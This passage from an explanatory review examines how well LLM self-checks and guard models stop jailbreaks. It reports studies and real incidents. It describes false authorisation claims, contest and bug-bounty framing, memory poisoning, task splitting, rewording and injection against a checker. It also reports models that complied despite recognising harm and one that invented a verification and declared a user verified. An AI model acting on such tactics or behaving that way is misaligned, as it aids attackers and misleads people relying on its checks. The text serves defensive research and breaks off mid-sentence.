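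Because the checker writes only one word for most harmless requests, it usually finishes long before the answer is complete. Wang and colleagues measured the extra delay as the total response time with the check minus the time without it. Over 95 per cent of ordinary prompts had no extra delay in three of the four set-ups, and about 80 per cent had none in the fourth. A user who watches a reply appear word by word could still notice a pause at the start, which total response time does not capture.

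They wrote two checking prompts. In the direct prompt, they ask the model to quote any part of the request that breaks its safety policy. In the intent prompt, they ask it to summarise what the user really wants and then judge the summary, which is an early form of the reasoning-based check. The average success rates across ten kinds of attack, most of them in readable language, were as follows.

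| Model, as both answerer and checker | No check | Direct prompt | Intent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 59.8% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4 | 31.5% | 5.0% | 9.4% |

The direct prompt was the better choice for GPT-4 and nearly useless for GPT-3.5. Both models also did worse against some attacks than the averages suggest. GPT-4 with the direct prompt stopped three of the ten attacks completely, but an attack that conveys its aim through clues still succeeded 26 per cent of the time. On GPT-3.5, even with the intent prompt, an attack that breaks the request into innocent-looking pieces succeeded 71 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent without a check.

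The check seemed to have little effect on ordinary users. GPT-4 answered 97.3 per cent of 805 everyday prompts without the check and 94.6 per cent with the direct prompt. But these were mostly general questions and coding tasks, so they are weak evidence of how the check affects people like the locked-out owner of the email account, whose harmless request sounds like a thief's.

Since GPT-4 was expensive, Wang and colleagues also trained a small Llama 2 model to imitate its verdicts on 38,961 English prompts. This checker added less than a tenth of a second on average. It shows how much a gate can depend on the answering model's own refusals. When the small checker guarded GPT-4 using the direct prompt, it passed 71.7 per cent of a set of harmful requests in Bengali, but GPT-4 alone gave unsafe answers to only 7.6 per cent. If the two had failed independently, the share getting past both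 would have been

$$0.717 \times 0.076 \approx 0.054,$$

and the measured figure was 6.0 per cent. That is about as good as two layers can be expected to get by chance. For an attack in which another model keeps rewording the request, the checker passed 17 per cent and GPT-4 answered 33 per cent. Independent failures would have let through 5.6 per cent, but the real figure was 15. Nearly every request that got past the checker also got an answer. Some of these may have been requests that the rewording had made harmless, but the rest fooled both models at once, and multiplying the two failure rates would badly overstate the protection.

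### Checking requests, replies or both

In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared three versions of the check, which read only the request, only the reply, or both. They took 100 harmful instructions from the public list AdvBench and had GPT-4 write 100 harmless ones, such as asking how to brew coffee.

Brown and colleagues tested an attack that adds a string of mostly meaningless characters to a harmful request. A search algorithm had optimised the string to make the answering model comply. Vicuna-7B complied with 4 per cent of the plain requests and 95 per cent of those with the string. When the researchers had Vicuna check whether the requests were safe, attack success fell to zero. It was also zero when Vicuna checked only the replies, and 3 per cent when it checked both.

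Purpose-built filters did far worse on the same attack. When they checked only Vicuna's replies, the attack still succeeded 86 per cent of the time with OpenAI's moderation service and 56 per cent with Microsoft's Azure filter. With Llama Guard 2, a guard model, it succeeded 83 per cent of the time, even though that model checked both the request and the reply. Brown and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard 2's training made it worse at judging unnatural-looking text, since the general model it was built from did much better.

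The false alarms make the perfect scores harder to interpret. These are the shares of harmless requests that each model marked as unsafe when it read only the request:

| Checker | Plain request | With a placeholder string | With the attack string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 2% | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 68% |

The placeholder was a row of exclamation marks, where the search for an attack string started. Vicuna objected to nearly every harmless request that ended in this placeholder. With the real attack string attached, three of the four checkers rejected every request, harmless ones included. Blocking those harmless requests hardly affects users, because nobody attaches an attack string to an ordinary question. But a checker could have scored 100 per cent on the attacked requests by reacting to the string and ignoring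 the harm. The models could recognise harm too, because they flagged harmful requests and passed harmless ones when no string was attached.

The commercial filters' results on this test call for more caution. Azure's filter reportedly flagged all the harmless requests with the string, but its score on the harmful ones works out to 3 caught in 100, so one of those figures is probably wrong.

### Attacks aimed at the checker

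The attacks so far had targeted only the answering model. Brown and colleagues then optimised strings to fool both the answering model and the checker, which took about four hours per string on one processor. With Vicuna in both roles and a check of the request alone, attack success rose from zero to 57 per cent in one version of the attack and 59 per cent in another. Against a check of the reply alone, an attack that reached the checker through the reply succeeded 67 per cent of the time. Checking both request and reply worked somewhat better, with attack success of 49 per cent in the worst case. A GPT-4 checker guarding Vicuna did best, with attack success of 10 per cent in the worst case.

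All of these rates are below the undefended 95 per cent, and Brown and colleagues conclude that the check still provides a significant level of defence. The totals support that, but in the worst cases the checker itself stopped almost nothing. In the attack that reached 59 per cent, the string had worked on the answering model for 61 per cent of requests, so the check removed only two points. In the reply-only attack, both figures were 67 per cent. Most of the improvement came because the attacker struggled to find one input that worked on both the answering model and the checker, and a better search might overcome that. With Llama 2 in both roles, one pair of strings reached 44 per cent, compared with 45 per cent undefended. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks are possible.

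The original reply check, from *LLM Self Defense*, did even worse when attacked directly. Wang and colleagues, who developed SelfDefend, optimised inputs against each of several checkers. The *LLM Self Defense* checker missed 99 per cent of harmful inputs under one attack method and 82 per cent under another, while SelfDefend's small trained checkers missed at most 9 per cent. Wang and colleagues were comparing a rival design with their own, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

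SelfDefend also weakened when automated attackers could prepare their inputs against the whole protected system, rather than against GPT-3.5 alone as in the earlier tests. With the small direct-prompt checker guarding GPT-3.5, the rewording attack's success rate rose from 7 to 22 per cent, and that of another automated attack rose from 3 to 17 per cent.

Self-Guard's weak point is its tag, since an attacker can pass the gate by getting the model to write "harmless". Wang and colleagues, who built Self-Guard, suggested replacing the tags with secret codes so that an attacker would not know which output to aim for. The model used the codes as accurately as the ordinary tags, but the researchers did not test whether secrecy stops such attacks. They also accept that there will always be a prompt that produces a harmful reply with a harmless tag.

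### Why the early numbers do not carry over

A result of zero in 100 leaves room for a real miss rate that matters. If a check misses a share $p$ of attacks, the chance of seeing no misses in 100 independent trials is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

So despite the perfect score, the self-check could still miss up to about 3 per cent of attempts, even for the same attack on the same kind of request. In a million such attempts, that would be up to about 30,000 misses.

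The AdvBench instructions also state the harmful aim openly. Brown's attack left that statement in the text and added the string after it, so the checker could still read the aim. Deceptive framing changes or hides the statement, as when the thief claims to own the email account.

Unreadable strings are also the easiest attacks to spot because they have high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text. In the SelfDefend tests on GPT-4, a filter that checked only perplexity let through 3 per cent of the string attacks and 100 per cent of every other kind. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey partly by the SelfDefend researchers, adds that even filters that look for harmful meaning can struggle when an attack hides its aim in a benign-looking prompt. The objection that string attacks are easy to spot applies mainly to Brown's study. Phute and colleagues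 failed to get the string attack working and relied on readable framings, and most of SelfDefend's attacks were readable too. SelfDefend's worst results came from readable attacks that hid or scattered the request's purpose.

The scoring was also crude. Brown and colleagues, like Ding and colleagues, counted any reply without refusal words as a successful attack, and the SelfDefend study did much the same for nearly all its attacks. When the Self-Guard researchers read the replies counted as failures of their method, most were harmless answers to harmful questions, such as advice on empathy in response to a question about promoting intolerance. Such errors inflate measured attack success with and without a check, so it is hard to know how much of a reported reduction was a reduction in harm.

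Finally, the models in these studies are old. Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were easy to jailbreak, so a self-check had more harmful responses to catch than it would with the strongest recent models.

### A retest on models from 2024

In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences on six small open models. The models were about two years old, but all were a generation newer than most of those in the original studies. The defences included Phute's reply check and the first published version of SelfDefend, from February 2024. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs safe prompts that sound alarming with unsafe ones, and none contained jailbreaks. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to classify each reply as a refusal or not.

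| Model | Unsafe requests accepted: no check | Reply check | SelfDefend | Safe requests refused: no check | Reply check | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% | 13.2% | 21.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% | 12.0% | 0.0% | 6.4% | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 17.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 25.6% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% | 80.8% |
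| Phi-3.5 Mini | 31.5% | 25.5% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 21.6% | 52.4% |

The reply check, which had caught nearly everything in 2023, reduced acceptance of unsafe requests by at most six points. On Llama 3.1 it made no difference to unsafe requests and quadrupled refusals of safe ones. The results probably differ partly because the two studies counted different things. Phute and colleagues started with clearly harmful replies, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted any unsafe request that the model did not refuse. Some replies to those requests may have been harmless, and a check that reads only the reply would be right to pass them.

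SelfDefend blocked most of the unsafe requests, but it also impaired responses to both everyday and alarming-sounding questions, a problem that its own tests on GPT-4 had not shown. With SelfDefend, Llama 3.1 refused 4.4 per cent of a set of ordinary user queries, but Mistral refused 67.7 per cent, up from 2.0 per cent without it. Mistral's score on a school mathematics test fell from 55 per cent to 1 per cent, while Llama 3.1's stayed at 81 per cent.

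## Which kinds of phrasing get a harmful request approved?

The criminals whose AI chat logs have come to light mostly did not use elaborate jailbreaks. *Keep going bro you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat-research group Talos, describes attackers' prompt histories from computers running AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed them online.

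Talos found that attackers most often simply claimed to be allowed to do the work, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding. Many attackers claimed to own the equipment involved. Others presented the work as a bug-bounty hunt, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws, or as a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into systems set up for the purpose. Some split risky work across sessions, saved a general permission in a file the model would reread later, or used neutral verbs instead of hostile ones.

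These logs do not give an attack success rate, because Talos published no counts of approved and refused requests. Talos could also study only attackers careless enough to expose their logs, and more careful ones may use other methods. But simple false claims were evidently enough for a good deal of real criminal work. Other kinds of deceptive framing violate different assumptions behind a check, and each needs a different fix.

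### False claims of permission, role or purpose

A checker that reads only text must either trust the claims in a request or guess which are false. These claims often affect whether a policy permits the request. If a policy allows authorised security testing, for example, claiming authorisation makes an otherwise forbidden request permissible, even though the requested action is the same. Many people who make such claims are telling the truth, so a checker that never believed them would wrongly refuse honest professionals.

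In one of the Talos logs, an operator wanted to send millions of old email addresses a fake account notice from a website, to find out which addresses still worked. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up with the site, and it called the plan close to phishing. The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to the site's former users, and that single claim was enough for the model to drop its objection. The names of the address lists pointed to other companies, but the model explained them away as labels that an internal team had given to its data exports. The operator had never offered that explanation, and elsewhere in the logs described the lists as audiences from third parties.

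State-backed attackers have used the same kind of claim. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, which Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, and the group broke into a few of its targets. Securitricks' *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (2026) summarises a report on several independent operators who presented requests for attack code as contests or vulnerability research. Traces of this pretext appeared in passwords and session names that the models generated, and defenders could search for those traces.

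Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how an unsupported claim of authorisation affects the model doing the checking. Nine open models approved or refused items from two public test sets, with or without a note saying that a supervisor had reported the request as authorised. On 754 harmful prompts, the note raised average approval from 15.6 to 29.8 per cent. On 250 unsafe actions by AI agents, it raised average approval from 53.0 to 73.5 per cent. Every model became more permissive. Even a note that described the authorisation as unverified raised approval, to 22.5 per cent for the prompts and 62.9 per cent for the actions.

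Those nine models are small or medium-sized, and none is recent. Hu also tested a newer one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 40 actions that would be legitimate only with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to company data. It approved 39.5 per cent of them when nobody claimed authorisation and 98.5 per cent when a note stated that the action was authorised. Approval fell to 6 per cent when the note labelled that claim as unverified. The model could evidently take the missing verification into account, but only when the claim was labelled as unverified.

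Hu found that telling the checker to distrust unverified claims worked on some models, while others remained vulnerable or began to refuse legitimate requests. Labelling individual claims as unverified has a similar drawback. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut approval of risky actions from 60 to 5 per cent, but it also cut approval of harmless actions from 70 to 40 per cent.

The label marking an authorisation as unverified can also get lost when AI agents shorten their notes before storing them, as they often do. When Hu had five models do this, the warning disappeared from 36 to 90 per cent of the notes, depending on the model. After one model had summarised a claim and another had compressed it, three checkers approved 57 to 81 per cent of the risky actions, compared with at most 5 per cent when the label was intact. Hu recommends that software carry the verification status in a separate data field,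 so that models can't remove it when summarising. Attackers can exploit the same weakness. A fraudster in the Talos logs wrote into a model's long-term memory that every target already had approval, and each new session began from that claim.

Another fix is to require proof from the user. Some of the models in the Talos logs refused to test a company's systems until the user supplied a written scope or the address of a bug-bounty programme, but they did not do so consistently. In one operator's 64 sessions, the model once required written authorisation before running attack code against a live website, but in other conversations it started password attacks after the user briefly claimed ownership.

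Proof that a user pastes into the conversation is also text, and can be as false as the original claim. Having the model test the user can make matters worse. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), models that had said they could not authenticate a self-described developer later invented a test when asked, marked the user's answers and declared the user verified. This declaration did not by itself give the user new access, but it would in an application that treated it as a login. Access should therefore be controlled by software that can check a credential.

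### When an owner and a thief send the same words

Some of these failures are plain mistakes. Many of Hu's harmful prompts would be harmful no matter who had approved them, so a better checker could learn to ignore claims of approval. The email account case is different because whether the request is harmful depends on a fact that isn't in the text.

Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that whether a request is safe to answer can depend on who is asking and why. For example, a question about which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise could come from a vaccine researcher or from somebody who wants a virus to escape immunity. Existing safety systems try to infer the user's identity and purpose from the conversation, but the user can make up whatever details would get the request approved.

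The miss rate $R$ and the share of harmless requests let through, $U$, make this exact. Suppose the owner and the thief send identical text, and let $a$ be the probability that the checker approves it. The checker has no way to apply one probability to owners and another to thieves, so among the people who send that text

$$R = U = a.$$

Thieves are approved exactly as often as owners, whether the checker approves everyone ($R=U=1$), blocks everyone ($R=U=0$), or gives a verdict that varies from run to run ($0<R=U<1$).

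Suppose 1,000 people ask in the same words how to get into an email account without the password, and 980 of them own the account while 20 are thieves. Even a perfect reader could learn from the sentence only that 2 per cent of its senders are thieves. Approving the request helps the 20 thieves, and blocking it turns away the 980 owners. Blocking is the better choice only if one stolen account does more harm than 49 needless refusals. The developer has to make that judgement, however well the model understands the sentence.

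A claim of ownership may help at first. Suppose there are 980 account owners and 20 thieves, and 60 per cent of the owners but only 10 per cent of the thieves say the account is theirs. A gate that approves only people who make this claim lets in 588 owners and 2 thieves. Once the thieves learn that the claim gets requests approved, all 20 make it and get in, while the gate still turns away the 392 owners who did not mention ownership. Thieves now make up 3.3 per cent of the people who claim ownership, up from 0.3 per cent. This is more than their 2 per cent share of everyone making requests, so the claim has become a slight sign of theft.

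A good model can weigh whether a story is plausible and compare it with the rest of the conversation. This would have helped in the mass-mailing case, where the names of the address lists, which the model had already discussed, contradicted the operator's claim. Some liars will give up, and a longer story gives the others more chances to make a mistake. In practice, a careful checker that reads the whole conversation can stop more liars than honest users.

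But a well-prepared thief can type any conversation that an honest owner could have, so the equation then applies to the whole conversation instead of the sentence. Human analysts face the same difficulty. Even with long logs to study, Talos found it hard to tell whether some of the people doing security work had a real client or had invented one to get past the model. The operator with 64 sessions kept test spreadsheets and had a report that named a security company, which suggested real consultancy. But the same operator acknowledged that a server did not belong to the target, and later tested passwords against that server.

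Safety test sets contain the same ambiguity. According to *The Safety Operator* (2026), the "harmless" requests in a well-known set of paired requests could often do damage too, and differ from their harmful twins only in intent. In one pair, the harmless request is for a program that encrypts a user's files, and the harmful one is for ransomware. A checker that approves the first and blocks the second gets full marks, but someone who wants ransomware can send the harmless request word for word.

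Another approach is to give only an answer that would be safe for everyone who might send that text, without trying to identify the sender. This works well for the email account, because the provider's recovery page helps the 980 owners and is of no use to the 20 thieves. *WildSEEK* (2026) uses this idea to score answers, giving no credit to an answer that would bring a harmful actor measurably closer to their goal.

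The recovery page does little for the authorised tester, because it does not help with testing a company's defences, and it does just as little for defenders in an emergency. In July 2026, while Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was dealing with a break-in, a cloud-based model refused to analyse its forensic data. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that the refusal delayed the company's response. When the same answer is useful to legitimate users and dangerous in the hands of attackers, no wording can help only the legitimate users. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about advanced biology. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work, so it should not be the only safeguard. Verifying the user's identity would add information from outside the text.

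### Fictional, historical and scholarly settings

A checker may infer an answer's purpose from the setting of the request. Novels describe murders, historians explain how weapons worked, and scientists study dangerous organisms, so a sensible policy allows for all of these. A false setting works because it changes the purpose the checker assumes, though the information may be just as usable outside that setting. The model can also focus on doing the task well and overlook the harm, as it can when harmful text appears inside a translation task.

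In the largest role-play case in Anthropic's threat report, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play the matches on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 artificial personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people and wrote about 2.36 million messages. The case involved no dangerous information, the standing instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion or role-play service, and nothing in an individual exchange showed that the person chatting was paying under false pretences. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some with people who had disclosed serious illness or distress, the model's reasoning noted the harm but the model continued in character, which is another instance of the recognition–action gap.

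Requests framed as scholarly work are harder to judge because the framing is often true. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a grant application that proposed making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Weeks later, Claude helped edit material from the same research, which now described the changes mainly as losses of biological function. In a separate case, Claude drafted a complete grant application on how a family of viruses disables the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the work was dual-use and emphasised weakening the virus. Anthropic does not assert that any of these scientists intended harm, and the same research could support vaccines. Its investigators were worried by the combination of the content with hidden accounts and institutional links, and much of that information was not in the text of the request.

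Developers can train models to recognise a particular framing. Hajizadeh (2026) found in *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RETROCOT)* that GPT-4o-family models gave harmful answers to 52 to 58 per cent of requests that used one framing. GPT-5-family models gave none, though they did not resist every related framing.

A more general fix is to ignore the setting and judge what the answer would let a reader do. Checking the reply works well for this, because working instructions are recognisable whether or not a character recites them. The difficulty is deciding how much detail a legitimate story or study needs. A strict rule will block some novelists and researchers, while a lenient one will let through some usable instructions. This approach also doesn't help with the dating apps, where the messages without the role-play were small talk and the harm came from customers not knowing that a machine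 had written them.

### Goals split into pieces or approached gradually

A check works only if the harm is visible in the unit it reads, such as a message, a reply or a conversation. An attacker can divide a harmful project into small requests and make each one look like routine work. A checker that reads them one at a time may judge each request correctly and still miss the harmful project.

Anthropic's threat report describes an Iranian group that used Claude to develop malware and phishing pages for surveillance of people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Its safeguards were less consistent when the group split the work into pieces that looked like ordinary web development and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for these pieces, so the size of the difference is unknown.

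A group in northern Yemen used the same approach to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. It concealed the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed the full aim. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all, and the group went on to test-fire a guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic detected these cases and selected them as notable, so they cannot show how often splitting the work succeeds or how much of it goes unnoticed.

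Software can also split a harmful task into parts. In the 2025 espionage campaign, a program assigned separate jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing stolen passwords, to different instances of Claude, and each job looked legitimate on its own. Talos describes a toolkit called Hephaestus that divided attacks among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the whole objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models had objected.

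In a gradual approach, the requests stay in one conversation but the purpose emerges late. One operator in the Talos logs began by asking for a tool to test defences against denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic. The model asked some questions about the target, then built it. It became clear only later that the tool was drawing in Android televisions, of which the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000. The model then objected repeatedly, but it had already delivered the basic tool. The opening request would have given it little basis for a verdict.

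The usual repair is to read more at once: the full conversation, several sessions, or everything an account has done. It can work, since it was the sustained activity of the espionage campaign that eventually triggered Anthropic's detection. A simple calculation shows both the benefit and the cost. Suppose a checker flags 5 per cent of the pieces of a malicious project and 1 per cent of the pieces of an honest one. If each project has 20 pieces and the verdicts are independent, the chances of at least one flag are

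$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64 \quad\text{and}\quad 1-0.99^{20}\approx 0.18.$$

Looking at the whole project catches far more malicious projects than any single verdict would. But if one flag were enough to stop a project, nearly a fifth of the honest ones would be stopped too.

Linking the pieces can also be impossible. The Iranian group spread its work over free accounts in 16 organisations. The platform behind the virus grant application sent another company's model the biology requests that Claude was likely to refuse, so neither company received all the requests. Sometimes even a complete record shows only ordinary office work. A buyer in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers, request price quotes and draft tender documents for goods with civilian and military uses. Anthropic notes that each request seemed mundane. The evidence of wrongdoing came largely from other documents, in which the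 buyer described the purchases as a way round European trade controls.

### Meaning hidden by wording, language or encoding

A checker must understand a request at least as well as the model that will answer it, but often it doesn't. Developers tend to use small, fast models as checkers to save time, and Wybitul points out that attackers can exploit the resulting gap in ability. A harmful request in a rare language or an unusual notation gets past the checker if only the answering model can understand it. SelfDefend's small checker, trained on English prompts, had this trouble with Bengali.

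A request can also ask for the answer in a form that a filter may miss. Anthropic hides most of Claude's detailed reasoning to prevent rival companies from training their own models on it. One company got the reasoning by having Claude translate it into various languages. A filter that looked for the original English text would not have matched the translations. The same company or others tried many techniques to extract the reasoning. In a trial of more than 12,000 requests, the vast majority failed, but the few that worked were enough to start a larger campaign.

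For criminals, plain rewording in the same language seems more useful than codes. The makers of Hephaestus preferred neutral phrasing in their agents' instructions. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator had Claude score a radio station's staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral label and kept the scoring. An election-manipulation business that targeted Malaysia responded similarly to refusals, negotiating blander wording while it kept building towards the same capability. In both cases, the work continued after a change of wording, even though the model had already identified the problem.

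Developers can translate or decode a message before checking it, and they can ask the checker to state in simple terms what the user wants, as SelfDefend's intent prompt does. Both steps help when the text has a hidden meaning that a reader can recover. But decoding covers only the notations developers thought to include, and blocking everything the checker cannot read would also block honest speakers of less common languages. Neutral wording is harder to catch because there may be nothing to decode. For example, a request to score articles against a list of criteria has no hidden meaning. If the checker no longer has the earlier conversation in which the criteria were openly political, the request is the same as one an honest editor might send.

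### Text addressed to the checker

A checker is supposed to treat the user's message as evidence, but the message can also contain instructions to the checker, like those that broke the prompt evaluator of December 2022. If the checker follows them, it no longer judges the request by the policy, so the attacker does not need to make the request look harmless.

A Russian-speaking criminal used the same weakness against an AI company's automated evaluation system. The attacker planted instructions in material the system processed, and the system revealed its credentials, including working keys to several AI providers' services. Within about four days, the attacker tried similar techniques on roughly thirty other AI companies. According to Anthropic, the attacker was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. The system was an evaluator, not a policy gate, but any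 model that reads hostile text to assess it has the same weakness.

Developers usually respond by putting tags around the message, running the check in a fresh context and limiting the output to true or false. But the checker still has to read the message, and an instruction planted there only needs to change "true" to "false". The consequences depend on what else the checker can access. The evaluation system gave away its keys because it had access to them, whereas a checker without credentials or tools can only return the wrong verdict.

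## What happens when the attacker can try again?

After a refusal, the thief in the email example can easily reword the request and send it again. A gate that stops nine versions has still failed if it passes the tenth. Many published attack success rates come from static tests, in which researchers send each prompt on a fixed list once. In an adaptive test, the attacker may rewrite the prompt after every failure, up to a set number of tries.

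Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a score that covers both kinds of test. With $n$ harmful goals and at most $K$ tries at each,

$$\text{ASR}_K=\frac{\text{number of goals with at least one harmful reply in } K \text{ tries}}{n}.$$

A static test has $K=1$. The score counts goals rather than replies, so extra tries can raise it but never lower it.

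Researchers who study other kinds of classifier learned to distrust static tests some years ago. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed thirteen published defences against inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. The designers had tested these defences against adaptive attacks, but their tests were incomplete.

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) ran static and adaptive tests on two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 300 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public test set. In the static test, they sent each HarmBench prompt once. In the adaptive test, a third small model acted as the attacker. It received a description of the behaviour and wrote its own prompt, using each reply to revise it,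 for up to ten tries. A separate classifier judged every reply, and the attack stopped at the first success.

They first tried AdvBench, the list of prompts that Brown and colleagues had used, but attacks on the undefended models succeeded on only 0.7 per cent of the prompts, so a defence could barely lower that rate.

### Protection for flagged requests only

Bayoumi and colleagues' first design had what they called a risk gate. A classifier read each request, and the software paraphrased the request and marked it as data only if the classifier flagged it as risky. This spared ordinary users the side effects of the protection, since most of their requests would go to the model unchanged.

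The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe. Those 116 accounted for 73 per cent of the successful attacks on this design, so a cleared request was more than four times as likely to succeed as a flagged one.

The trouble is general. Let $m$ be the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses, $s_m$ the attack success rate on those, and $s_f$ the rate on the ones it flags. The overall rate is

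$$A = m\,s_m+(1-m)\,s_f \;\ge\; m\,s_m.$$

Better protection for flagged requests lowers only $s_f$, so it cannot reduce $A$ below $m\,s_m$. If the gate blocks everything it flags, then $s_f=0$ and $A=m\,s_m$.

On Qwen, 26.3 per cent of the static attacks got past this design. If the 73 per cent share holds for Qwen alone, attack success would still have been about 19 per cent even if no flagged request had succeeded. About half of the cleared requests would also have succeeded, compared with 34 per cent of all requests on Qwen with no defence. That would mean the classifier tended to miss the requests Qwen was most likely to answer, much as SelfDefend's small checker and GPT-4 sometimes failed on the same rewordings.

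Bayoumi and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on this design. An attacker who can try again could reword a request until the classifier clears it, and the request would then reach a model with no added protection. The researchers removed the gate and protected every request instead.

### A check on every reply

In the final design, the software first hardens the request by putting markers around the user's message, telling the model to treat everything between them as data, and reminding it of its safety obligations. After replying, the same model reviews its reply for harm in a fresh context. If the model judges the reply harmful, the software replaces the reply with a refusal.

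The table compares this layered design with each of the two input defences on its own.

| Defence | Qwen, static | Qwen, ten tries | Llama, static | Llama, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Marked user text | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both, plus reply check | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered design had the lowest attack success in every column, but on Qwen the attacker still succeeded on nearly half of the behaviours. The static test was also a poor way to compare the simpler defences. On Llama, the reminder and the markers looked equally good in that test, but an attacker with ten tries beat the markers about twice as often as the reminder. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can argue a model out of treating text as data, but has less to argue against when the model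 is plainly told its safety obligations.

An attacker might gain from extra tries by learning from the replies or by having more chances. To separate the two, the researchers hid Qwen's replies from the attacker on 100 of the behaviours and told it only that each attempt had failed. Against the layered design, the attacker succeeded on 41, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 in the static test. Most of the increase therefore came from having more chances, so less informative refusals would probably help little. A more capable attacker might learn more from the same replies.

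They also repeated the ordinary attack with a different random seed. The total was again 48, but about a quarter of the individual behaviours changed outcome across the undefended and layered runs. An attack that fails to elicit a behaviour in ten tries may therefore succeed in the next ten.

**Why the reply check helped.** With both input defences but no reply check, static attack success on Qwen was 18.3 per cent, only two points lower than with the markers alone. Adding the check cut this to 9.7 per cent. On Llama, the check cut it from 6.0 to 4.0 per cent. Both input defences depend on the model following an instruction while it reads the attacker's message, so wording that makes it ignore one may make it ignore the other. The reply check runs in a context that doesn't include the attacker's message.

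Bayoumi and colleagues report that, under repeated attack on Qwen, the attacker beat the reminder on 73 per cent of the behaviours where it also beat the markers. This overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attacker beat the reminder on 60 per cent of all behaviours. Some behaviours are also easier to obtain whatever the defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured this effect on a stack of seven safeguards. No two safeguards failed together clearly more often than two separate runs of the same attack succeeded together on a model with no safeguard. The direct comparison, 18.3 against 20.3 per cent, is better evidence that a second input defence added little.

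The model checks its own replies, so it passes any harmful reply that it does not recognise as harmful. Going by the percentages, in the static test Qwen's check stopped 26 of the 55 harmful replies that reached it, and Llama's stopped 6 of 18. Phute and colleagues had reported rates of 96 to 100 per cent, but for plainly harmful replies. An attacker with more tries can look for a form of the answer that the model will both write and approve.

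Under repeated attack, attack success rose by 35.3 points on Qwen but only 7.7 on Llama. Bayoumi and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the models judge their own output, but the figures support this only in part. Llama's check did not catch a larger share than Qwen's in the static test, and the reminder alone already held the attacker to 16.3 per cent on Llama. Adding the check lowered this to 11.7 per cent, a drop that could be chance ($p=0.10$). Much of Llama's advantage may come from its greater readiness to refuse. A developer would have to test the check on the model that will use it.

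The layered design made both models refuse more harmless requests. On the 250 safe but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest, refusals rose from 9.6 to 19.6 per cent on Qwen and from 8.0 to 25.6 per cent on Llama. Ordinary traffic would produce fewer of these refusals, but the locked-out owner of the email account sends this kind of request. Refusals of XSTest's unsafe prompts were already high and rose by only 1.5 percentage points on each model.

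The reply check caused 16 of the 49 false alarms on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. The model itself refused in the other cases, but even with no defence Qwen refused 24 of the 250 prompts and Llama 20. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from the check on Qwen and from hardening the request on Llama. These counts slightly understate how many false alarms the check would cause on its own, because it could not reject answers that the hardened model had already refused to give. On Llama, a reply check without the hardening might still offer a better trade-off, but Bayoumi and colleagues did not test one. The check adds little computing time, because the model only reads the reply and writes a single word.

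### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose that every try succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. All $n$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success})=1-(1-p)^n.$$

For the layered design, the static rates predict

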